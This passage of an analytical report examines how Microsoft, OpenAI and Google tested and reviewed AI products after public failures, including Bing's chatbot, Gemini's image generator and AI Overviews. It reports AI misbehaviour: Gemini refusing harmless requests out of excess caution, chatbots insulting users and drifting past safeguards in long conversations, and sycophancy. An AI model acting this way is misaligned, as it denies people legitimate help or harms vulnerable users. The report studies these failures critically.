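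Mehdi defended the public test by saying "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticises this approach and argues that companies should make products safe before release. Mehdi has a point about faults that nobody has seen before, but his defence is poor here because users in India had already seen this fault and told Microsoft about it.

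### The dispute over the joint safety board

The tests in India also led to a dispute over whether Microsoft had followed its own launch review. Microsoft (2023), a policy paper for the British government's AI safety summit, describes a Deployment Safety Board that the company ran with OpenAI. The two companies established the board's procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability levels above which a model had to go to the board before its first release, and staff documented in detail the risks they had found and what they had done about them. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product. The company wrote that it had used the board's process for several models, including GPT-4.

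Microsoft did not reveal until March 2023 that the Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding the model to Bing because it might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TechYes relays.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that some OpenAI employees thought Microsoft had put a new, inadequately tested version of GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the newspaper that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4.

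Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the subject in The New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their finding that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without clearance from the joint board and after OpenAI had advised against it. Microsoft eventually reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. As Madhyamam reports it, the confirmation does not mention the board.

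OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from The New Yorker in which an employee took the board member Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

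It is unclear whether the chatbot that insulted Gupta ran on GPT-4. Microsoft said it began the Indian tests with earlier models. That may be true, but the tests lasted two years, and the company could have changed models during them. If Gupta did talk to GPT-4, the skipped review and the missed complaint concerned the same system, and Microsoft lost two chances to find the fault before February.

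Even without that link, the case shows a weakness in the release process. Microsoft and OpenAI already had a review that was supposed to come before release. If The New Yorker's account is right, a product team could bypass it, perhaps because Microsoft regarded the Indian deployment as a test, not a release. Users were exposed to the chatbot either way. Better tests would not fix this weakness, because a model could still reach the public before anyone had to look at the results.

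### What Microsoft changed after Tay and after Bing

The Bing chatbot was Microsoft's second public failure with a chatbot. In March 2016 the company released Tay, which talked to people on Twitter and learned from them. Tay soon posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and wrote that the company would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent.

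Some evidence suggests that this embarrassment changed the company. Mollman reports that Scott called it a catalysing event, after which Microsoft "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid similar mistakes. When Semafor asked about Sydney, a spokesperson said that past lessons had helped shape the company's approach to responsible AI, particularly its AI principles. By 2022 Microsoft also had an Office of Responsible AI, which published a 27-page standard for its products. Brad Smith, the company's president, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers worked together before the Bing launch to study possible harms and build ways to measure them.

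Microsoft had done more than apologize for Tay, but Bing still failed within days. The company had learned from Tay mainly about malicious users, which only partly prepared it for Bing, whose failures also involved people who were curious, bored or annoyed. Microsoft did have testers who used the new Bing without attacking it, but they evidently did not try enough long conversations.

Microsoft described a more useful kind of test in April 2023, in *The new Bing*. It works in four steps:

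1. Experts write templates for conversations that could lead to a particular kind of harmful content.
2. A language model plays the user and follows the template in a conversation with Bing.
3. GPT-4 labels the resulting conversations as harmful or not, using guidelines that the experts have refined until its labels largely agree with human ones.
4. Microsoft calculates from the labels how well the chatbot avoids harmful content.

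Microsoft said it updates and reruns such measurements whenever the product changes, and adds tests when it finds new problems. A method like this could have caught the fault in Bing, since a simulated user can keep arguing for 50 turns. But Microsoft did not say how long the simulated conversations were. It said it measured jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), harmful content and statements unsupported by the sources, categories that might not cover the chatbot's declaration of love to a married journalist.

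Later documents suggest that the change lasted. In October 2023 Microsoft said its red team for Bing looked at harm to ordinary users as well as attacks. It was also introducing procedures for a team independent of the product groups to test every generative AI product it classed as high-risk. In November 2026 Microsoft was still testing Copilot with generated conversations, alongside conversations with human participants, and had testers play both friendly and hostile users before release.

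This looks like a real process change, but it is less certain that the public embarrassment caused it, because Microsoft was already building measurement tools before the launch. The company says the preview taught it about long conversations, but the change it links to that lesson is the cap on conversation length. It does not say whether a poor result in the simulated conversations would block a release.

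The later trouble with Copilot Designer is also evidence against a broad improvement. Shane Jones, who warned Microsoft about the image generator, was one of its own engineers, while the Indian users had posted on a support forum from outside the company. In both cases Microsoft had a warning months before the press coverage and did not do enough about it.

### The same weakness in ChatGPT

In February 2023, Microsoft said publicly that long conversations caused problems in its Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's model. OpenAI also acknowledged problems with long conversations in August 2025, as it faced a lawsuit over a teenager's long conversations with ChatGPT. It said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone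 first mentioned wanting to die, but give an answer that went against its safeguards after many more messages.

This version of the fault is much more dangerous than Bing's, and users are much less likely to expose it by posting screenshots. Roose published his conversation because he was a journalist and found it alarming, but a person in distress who finds a chatbot comforting has little reason to post the transcript. OpenAI's safety tests already covered questions about suicide by May 2025, but a model that passes when the question opens the conversation can still fail when it comes after a hundred messages.

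OpenAI has since tested for this, and in October 2025 it reported that an updated version of GPT-5 remained more than 95% reliable in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its standard safety tests for future models now also cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide. Emotional reliance usually builds up over many turns, so single questions would be a poor way to test for it.

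Replaying real conversations, a method Williams and colleagues tested, could also help. If the sample includes long conversations, the new model has to respond with all the earlier messages in its context. But the old model wrote the earlier replies, so a test that replaces only the last reply may miss drift that builds on the new model's own answers. To find that kind of drift before release, a developer has to let the new model hold the whole conversation with a simulated user or a patient tester.

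## Google's revised launch review after the Gemini image failure

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard. About three weeks later, users of X were posting obviously wrong pictures that it had produced. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, reported that Gemini had drawn women or people of colour as Vikings, Nazis and the Pope, and had sometimes declined to draw white people. Fortune (2024) reproduced a post from a user who had made a game of trying to get a picture of a white man and had not yet succeeded. Microsoft had capped the length of conversations in response to its own chatbot's problems the year before, but a cap would not have prevented these errors, because a single request could produce them.

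### The two causes Google gave

Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, published the company's explanation on 23 February and gave two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range makes no sense. Second, the model had "over time" become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it mistook for sensitive ones. Raghavan did not explain how this happened. Google had also tuned the feature to avoid violent images, sexual images and pictures of real people. Training a model to refuse such requests may make it refuse too broadly, for example by treating any mention of race as dangerous.

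A tester needs different prompts to find each fault. Asking for a medieval pope would reveal the misplaced variety, while asking for a white vet with a dog, one of Raghavan's examples, might reveal the refusals. Refusals are easy to overlook because they don't break any rule against harmful content. Google notes in *Imagen 3* (2024), its technical report on the image model that Gemini adopted later that year, that a model that refused every request could comply with all the company's safety policies and still be useless.

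### How a correction for bias caused the new fault

Google had a good reason to vary the people in Gemini's pictures. For the *Imagen 3* report, it generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and sorted the people in them by skin tone on a ten-shade scale. With Imagen 2, the model that drew Gemini's pictures in February 2024, 71% of the people had one of the three lightest shades and almost none had one of the two darkest. Critics had already attacked OpenAI's image tools for drawing mostly white professionals. Google Photos had also once labeled Black people as gorillas, and an NPR story carried by LAist presents the Gemini failure as the result of trying to avoid another controversy about race.

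Google has not explained exactly how the tuning worked. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* compares the chatbot to a manager because it adds an interpretation to each request before passing it to Imagen 2. On this account, Gemini's instructions probably contained a diversity rule for pictures of people doing everyday things, and the chatbot applied it to all pictures of people. Google did not confirm this, but it fits what users saw. Albergotti also blamed the software around the image model rather than the model itself.

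If the chatbot adds a random ethnicity and sex to every request for a person, "a doctor" might become "a doctor, a South Asian woman", and the doctors will vary over many requests. But "a German soldier in 1943" might become "a German soldier in 1943, a South Asian woman", and the image model will draw that too.

One improvement would be to leave unchanged any request that already mentions race or sex. That would protect "a Black teacher" but not the request for a soldier, which mentions neither. For that request, the software would have to work out who served in the German army before deciding whether to add anything. Gemini's language model could probably have answered that question in text, but apparently nothing made it check before rewriting the request.

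Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much accuracy such an instruction costs. They compiled 756 test cases, each a group of people who took part in a historical event, and used Wikipedia to establish the participants' race or sex. They then had two image generators draw the groups, with and without an instruction to show diverse people, and used software to classify the faces. One of their scores checks each picture against seven racial groups:

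accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7.

If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, the score is (1 + 4) / 7, or 71%. Each group the picture gets wrong lowers the score by about 14 percentage points.

OpenAI's generator DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% without a diversity instruction and 56.6% with one, a difference of slightly more than one extra mistake for every two pictures. The generator was often wrong about history even without the instruction, although some of the errors may come from the software that classified the faces. When the researchers retrieved facts about the participants from Wikipedia and added them to the request, the score rose to 68.6%, even with the diversity instruction. Google could therefore have kept the variety in pictures of doctors and still drawn soldiers more accurately if its chatbot had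 looked up the history first.

### The reviews before launch

Google was already reviewing its generative AI projects before the feature came out. According to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company reviewed all of them against its published principles and completed more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. Reviewers discussed photorealistic images of people, weighed the risk of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits for small businesses and creators, and agreed to offer the technology with strict testing and filters. Those risks come from people misusing a generator, but Gemini failed on ordinary requests in February 2024.

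SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that Google added images of people only after several internal reviews, but did not test "all the ways that the feature might deliver unexpected results". No company can test them all, but this fault was probably common, unlike the rare ones that test sets tend to miss. If even one in ten historical requests went wrong, testing 50 of them would have had a 99.5% chance of revealing the fault.

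The testers may have been too alike to think of those requests. Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, told NPR that the company studies its products extensively before release, but with employees who are "in the same bubble". However, the more than 1,000 employees whose feedback Google drew on in 2023 represented 39 countries and regions, and more than half lived and worked outside the United States. They still all worked for Google, and the company does not say how many tried the image generator.

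NPR also reported that Gemini blocked requests for Nazis but would draw a "1940s German soldier". Somebody at Google had evidently classed pictures of Nazis as offensive content, and the block may have kept testers from finding out whom Gemini would draw in the uniform.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the language models behind the chatbot, describes assessing risks in a model and again in the product that contains it. If the chatbot caused the fault by rewriting requests, testers could not have found it by testing Imagen 2 alone and would have needed to use the finished product.

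Standard bias tests might have given the faulty version good scores. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups alike. A chatbot that ignores race would do well on those 32, even if it suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of China's last emperor, as Gemini did in one of the paper's examples.

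Wang and colleagues propose a better test, in which half of the 16,000 questions call for distinguishing between groups and the other half call for treating them the same. A model that always does one or the other will do badly on half of the questions. A developer could test an image generator similarly by mixing requests for doctors with requests for Vikings.

The underlying problem is not unique to Google. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) cites recent studies in which current models still do poorly on questions of this kind. It suggests that the models may know about the relevant differences but replace a hard question about fairness with an easier one.

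### The pause and Pichai's memo

On 22 February, Google announced that it was pausing Gemini's generation of images of people and would release an improved version "soon". Four days later, Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said the feature could return within a few weeks, but it took six months.

Google's pause on generating images of people was more thorough than a list of blocked words, because rewording a request was unlikely to get around it. But it also blocked all harmless portraits and kept outsiders from studying the fault. Wan and colleagues wanted to include Gemini in their experiment but couldn't because Google had switched the feature off. The pause also didn't address problems with Gemini's written answers, one of which had equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's.

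Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, but would not promise that Gemini would never produce embarrassing or offensive results. Sourojit Ghosh, who studies bias in image generators at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that he was disappointed by this, since a company with Google's data should be able to meet such a basic standard. Raghavan's caution was realistic for a system that can draw almost anything, but Ghosh's complaint is fair for faults that Google could easily have foreseen, including this one.

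Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on 27 February. Albergotti published the full memo, and Google confirmed it. Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" and said that the company would review what had happened and "fix it at scale". He promised five things:

- structural changes
- updated product guidelines
- improved launch processes
- robust evaluations and red teaming
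- technical recommendations

Most of these are process changes that could help with faults other than the one users had found. But the memo gives no dates, names nobody responsible for any of the five, and does not explain how the next launch would differ. Pichai also reported "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts" after only a few days of work. That speed suggests that engineers were adjusting the chatbot's instructions or filters, since training a new image model takes much longer.

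### The April 2024 reorganisation

About seven weeks later, Pichai gave more detail in *Building for our AI future*. He told employees that Google was moving the responsible-AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind, closer to where it builds its models. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in testing. It was also standardising launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red teaming and on evaluations of whether answers were accurate and "responsive to our users' prompts". That last phrase describes what had gone wrong in February, although the note never mentions the image failure.

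Google presented the same note as a set of changes to "improve velocity and execution". Pichai wrote that he wanted to simplify decisions and help the company work "better and faster". One of the note's four parts covered responsible AI. Pichai also announced that Google was merging the teams that build AI models and combining the groups responsible for phones and software, and he warned employees not to use the workplace to debate politics.

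Speed and better testing can go together. A team that knows the launch requirements from the start can prepare for them and avoid a late argument with reviewers. But Albergotti thought the failure showed how fast Google was moving after competition in generative AI forced a slow company to hurry. If he was right, a reorganisation meant to increase speed could easily undermine the extra testing. The note does not specify whether a bad test result would delay a launch.

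Safety staff who work alongside the people building models can find faults earlier, when they are easier to fix, but they may find it harder to criticise close colleagues. The February fault seems to have arisen in the chatbot, not in the image model. For that kind of fault, the extra testing in Trust and Safety and the common launch requirements for features look more useful than the move to DeepMind.

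### How images of people returned

In August 2024, Google began to let Gemini generate images of people again, with Imagen 3 replacing Imagen 2. Google set out the terms in *New in Gemini*. At first, only paying subscribers and business customers could generate people, through an early access version in English. Google excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It said it had made technical improvements and added better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and "clear product principles".

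Google expanded access slowly. In October 2024, free users got Imagen 3 but still could not use it to draw people, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). In *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, Li found that some free accounts could generate images of people in early 2025, about a year after the pause.

None of the excluded categories covers historical scenes, so Google had to make Gemini draw Vikings and soldiers properly, whereas it kept the gorilla label blocked. The ban on photorealistic pictures of identifiable people presumably removed some of the riskiest requests, such as a lifelike portrait of a particular pope.

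Google describes its tests of the new model in the *Imagen 3* report, and two of them covered errors much like those in the February failure. Red teamers looked for historical inaccuracies as well as harmful stereotypes. A separate team checked whether the people in a picture matched the request, both when the request named a demographic group and when it implied one through history or culture. Google reports that the model "matched user expected behavior", but does not say how many requests the team tried or how many failed.

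A team outside the group that developed the model tested it with prompts that the developers could not train on. Withholding the prompts matters because a model can improve on familiar test questions without improving in general. The results went to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed the model before release.

Imagen 3 also drew a more varied population by itself:

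| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in professions with one of the three lightest skin tones | 71% | 59% |
| People in professions with skin tone 7 or 8 of 10 | 5% | 13% |
| General requests for people where every picture showed the same perceived gender | 50% | 15% |

These improvements may have been part of the fix, though Google doesn't say so. If the image model already draws doctors with a range of skin tones and genders, the chatbot can add less variety and is less likely to add it in the wrong place. Imagen 3's images still skewed towards light skin and male faces.

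All these results concern only the image model. Google warns in the report that products built on Imagen 3 may perform differently, and says it runs further tests on each product. The chatbot probably caused the February fault, so those product tests matter more, but Google has published much less about them. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies describe how they manage AI risks, Google says only in general terms that it tests whether an application follows the relevant policies.

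### The launch review as Google documents it

The most recent full account is Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026). A Google red team for harmful content completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Automated tools search for further weaknesses, and a newer team evaluates unfamiliar kinds of product, such as agents that act on a user's behalf. For its most advanced models, Google also uses outside evaluators such as Apollo Research and gives early access to the UK government's AI Security Institute.

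A forum at Google DeepMind called Launch Review approves model releases. Applications such as the Gemini chatbot go through central risk reviews by experts and through other forums for particular kinds of product. Reviewing models and applications separately makes sense after the image failure of February 2024, because a sound model can become faulty inside a product. But Google had already described assessments at both levels in 2023.

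It is less clear who makes the final launch decision. In 2024 Google wrote that the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed models "to make release decisions". In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it wrote that the council "informs" such decisions. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) gives the launch decision to executives with expertise in responsible AI, and the 2026 report does not mention the council. Google may have moved the authority to a different group or only changed how it describes the same arrangement.

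The forum that approves releases can presumably also refuse them, but Google does not state in the 2026 report what result would require a refusal, and it gives no example of a launch that the forum delayed or rejected. Reviewers decide whether a product's safeguards are adequate or need strengthening. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed in 2025 which of its tests could halt a launch and which only tracked a problem. Google's closest equivalent is a set of capability thresholds for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which would not cover an inaccurate picture of a pope.

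Google has an unusually specific launch requirement for applications that generate images, audio or video. According to the 2025 report, they must include a reliable way to show where that content came from, such as SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Outsiders can test this requirement with the SynthID checker that Google has since built into the Gemini app, but they have no similar way to test most of the others.

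The table sets each promise in Pichai's memo against Google's later statements and the evidence available outside the company.

| Promise in February 2024 | What Google later said it did | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural changes | Moved responsible-AI teams to DeepMind and to Trust and Safety | The announcement, but not how much influence the teams have over launches |
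| Updated product guidelines | Adopted principles for the Gemini app, beginning with "Follow your directions" | The published principles, and whether Gemini's answers follow them |
| Improved launch processes | Standardised requirements; set up review forums for models and applications | The watermark, but not the reviewers' decisions or reasons |
| Robust evaluations and red teaming | Added tests for historical errors; ran over 350 exercises in 2025 | Summary results for Imagen 3, but not the prompts or the failure rate |
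| Technical recommendations | Made unspecified improvements and adopted Imagen 3 | Gemini's pictures |

Google does not always publish the documents it promises on time. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the public summary of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A spokesperson said that the model had gone through testing before release, but outsiders could not verify this.

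Google appears to have changed its process, and its new tests for historical errors match the February failure so closely that the failure almost certainly prompted them. Google also describes broader changes. It now monitors social media for signs of trouble after a launch, so public complaints are a formal part of how it finds faults. It also lists reduced sycophancy among the improvements in Gemini 3. Sycophancy had embarrassed OpenAI in 2025, so Google may be learning from its competitors' failures as well.

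Anyone can check whether Google fixed the original fault by asking Gemini for a picture of a Viking. Google's later launches are a better test of whether the new review can catch faults that nobody has posted about yet, because the Viking request only checks for a known one.

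## Google's launches under the revised review

In April 2024, Pichai announced standard launch requirements for AI features and more testing for accuracy. Google's new launch review faced a big test in mid-May, when the company launched AI Overviews, written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Google expected them to reach hundreds of millions of Americans within a week and more than a billion people by the end of the year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*.

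Users soon posted summaries that treated eating rocks as a serious suggestion and recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. Google had introduced the feature as an experiment a year earlier, so the company had a year of real searches to learn from. 9to5Google (2024) noticed that by the launch the feature seemed to show summaries less often than it had at first.

### How jokes became advice

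AI Overviews starts with a search, whereas an ordinary chatbot can answer from what its model learned in training. Google's ranking system finds pages that match the query, and a customised version of the Gemini model writes a summary of them with links to its sources. Google argued in *AI Overviews*, a blog post from about two weeks after the launch, that this design makes the feature less likely than other language models to invent facts.

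A summary can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. Google's example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly any serious pages discuss it, a gap that Google calls a "data void". However, a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject. The search found that page, and the model summarised it as if it were serious. The pizza advice came from a discussion forum.

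A joke page does more damage when no serious page covers the same question. If nine cookery pages recommend using less sauce and a tenth recommends glue, the model can compare the tenth with the other nine. With a single page about eating rocks, it can rely only on what it learned in training. A chatbot without the search results would probably have answered the question sensibly, so the rule that tied summaries to web pages, which Google intended to prevent errors, may have caused this one.

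Before launch, Google tested the feature with red teaming, samples of typical searches and a trial on part of its search traffic. Such samples would almost never include the rocks question, because practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread.

Google also complained of faked screenshots, some of which showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant or leaving dogs in cars. It said those summaries had never appeared and encouraged people to check by running the searches themselves. That check doesn't work once Google has withdrawn a summary, because the search then looks the same to outsiders whether the screenshot was real or fake.

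### What Google repaired in 2024

Google reported making more than a dozen technical improvements and described some of them. The table classifies those and Google's removal of individual summaries.

| Measure | What it affects | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better detection of nonsensical queries | Whether a summary appears | Symptom patch |
| Limits on satire and humour | Choice of sources | Repair of the cause |
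| Limits on user-written content that could mislead | Choice of sources | Repair of the cause |
| Restrictions on queries where summaries were less helpful | Whether a summary appears | Symptom patch |
| Further restrictions on health queries | Whether a summary appears | Symptom patch |
| Removal of summaries that break content policies | Individual summaries | Symptom patch |

Withholding a summary is a symptom patch because it does not change how the system writes summaries. It is a better patch than Google's block on the gorilla label because users still get the ordinary search results. Showing no summary is also the right response when no good pages exist.

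The limits on sources address the cause of the bad advice, and later evidence suggests that they lasted. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 14% of the pages cited in summaries came from platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 50% of the links on the first page of results for the same searches. Reddit alone supplied less than 1%. The paper has no comparable figures from before Google's changes, and its list of platforms omits smaller forums, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to those changes.

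A limit on satire also does not cover pages that are wrong but serious. People who promote conspiracy theories usually mean what they write, so a filter for jokes would not catch their pages. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) presents research that found this problem more than two years after the launch.

None of the measures in the table changed Google's launch process. Google did not announce a test that later search features would have to pass, such as a set of questions answered only on joke pages. It may have added one privately.

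Google made two claims about errors in its summaries, but neither shows how often the summaries were wrong. It found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. This rate covers harmful, obscene and otherwise forbidden content, so it would not include a summary that gave the wrong date for a battle. Google also said the feature was about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that it already showed above search results, but it did not publish the accuracy of either.

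### The health summaries of January 2026

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that AI Overviews was giving misleading health advice. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Other summaries listed normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with liver disease might wrongly think their results were normal and put off seeing a doctor.

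Google withdrew its summaries for two queries, one about the normal range for liver blood tests and the other about the normal range for liver function tests. Two days after The Guardian reported the removals, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that neither search produced a summary. But Google had removed summaries only for specific phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* recounts The Guardian's finding that slightly rewording the queries could still produce a summary.

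Microsoft's blocked phrases in Copilot Designer had the same weakness. In 2024 Google wrote that it did not simply "fix" queries one by one, but in this case it seems to have done that, at least at first. A Google spokesperson said the company does not comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements where summaries lack context.

Google also told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. This may be true, but it does not answer the complaint about the liver tests, because a range that matches a hospital's web page can still mislead a patient to whom it doesn't apply.

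Google continued to summarise health searches. In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues got a summary for 27% of the health queries they tried, about twice the rate for all queries. In August, *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (McPhee, 2026) reported that extensive summaries of health searches were taking visitors away from charities' websites.

A patient who trusts a misleading range has no reason to post a screenshot of it. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when such advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. In this case, a newspaper and medical experts found the problem.

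### How accurate the summaries were in 2026

The best-known independent test measured how often the summaries were correct. The AI company Oumi ran it at the request of The New York Times, using 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, according to the Times report carried by the Miami Herald.

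In the study described in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), GPT-5 compared each Google summary with the known answer, a second model checked every claim against the cited passages, and people verified a small sample of both models' judgements. Of the 1,609 summaries that Oumi could fully assess in the second round, only 39% were correct and had support for every claim. On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported by the cited passages fell from 52% to 38%.

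Google said the study had "serious holes", The Decoder reported. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The second objection is fair, since deliberately hard questions may well exaggerate the error rate on everyday searches. Oumi also could not know all the text Google's model had used, so some claims may have had support outside the cited passages.

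Xu and colleagues used more realistic searches but tested instead whether the cited pages supported each claim. They ran 55,393 trending American searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. A language model split the summaries into separate claims and compared 98,020 of them with the text of the cited pages. Two people rechecked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.

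About 11% of the claims lacked support. Most of these, 7% of all claims, did not appear in any page the researchers could read. For the other 4%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed with each other. The true rate may be lower because the researchers did not collect pages from social media. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Weather reports also changed between the search and the check, which made some correct summaries look wrong.

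The unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the summaries. 42% of summaries had none, compared with the roughly 22% expected if each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support and each summary had 13 claims, roughly the average (0.89^13). Google could therefore remove a large share of the errors by withholding a minority of summaries, if it could identify which ones to withhold.

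Health had the best result of the 19 subjects, with 95% of claims supported. This is only mildly reassuring, because the sample included just 74 health summaries and a list of liver ranges copied correctly from a good website would get full marks.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google promised at an international summit in 2024 to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments, and had made related pledges to the White House in 2023. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of those promises.

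Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He said Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have finished them but held back the results until every user had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

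Google's policy fits the second explanation better. Google called the release a "preview", and in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) it promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. A longer report appeared in late June. But people were already using the preview, so the label made little difference to the risk they faced.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had a technical defence, since a promise to "publicly report" does not set a deadline. The lawmakers also complained that Google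 would not confirm whether the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google confirmed in its reply that the institute had.

Google's practice has improved since then. In November 2025 it published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which it said contained more information than earlier cards, and a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. It later named several of the outside testers. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* explains that Google relied on the Pro model's safety report for the smaller Flash model because Flash was less capable. That is reasonable for dangers that grow with a model's abilities, but Bankston had warned that versions tuned for a particular purpose can behave very differently from the original model.

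Google first gave its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. This did not count as deployment under the lawmakers' definition. On 13 October, Google published a post about its safety work (Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on independent testing for several kinds of severe risk. This is a large improvement on six pages in 2025, and the criticism may have contributed to it.

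These reports mostly cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so better documentation of the models does not help outsiders judge AI Overviews, which runs on a customised model inside a different product. Xu and colleagues note that Google does not publish its criteria for when a summary appears.

### Whether a different review would have found the faults

Google may have designed its new review too narrowly around the image scandal. The new tests it described in most detail checked pictures for historical errors and stereotypes, which would not have caught AI Overviews treating a satirical article about rocks as fact. Alternatively, AI Overviews might have failed under any review, because it draws on the whole web and Google receives billions of searches a day.

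The May 2024 launch is weak evidence for either view. It came about a month after Pichai announced the standard requirements and a year after the experiment began, so Google may have done most of the testing under the old rules.

Repeating jokes as fact was a new failure for Google's search summaries, but the risk was foreseeable because Google knew that the web contains satire and that people joke on forums. No review could have covered every strange question. But a tester could have checked for this problem without predicting the question about rocks, by turning a hundred satirical headlines into questions and counting how many summaries repeated the joke.

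The health summaries are stronger evidence against the revised review, because Google had had almost two years to put it into practice. Google had also singled out health for extra protection in 2024, so neither the product's novelty nor a preoccupation with images explains the failure well. Google's reply to Gizmodo suggests that its reviewers checked whether a summary agreed with good sources but not whether a patient could safely act on it, which is a more likely explanation. Google had clinicians examine the examples after The Guardian complained, but it could have asked them before release to read summaries for the most common health searches and say which patients each one might mislead.

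## How a flattering ChatGPT update passed OpenAI's checks

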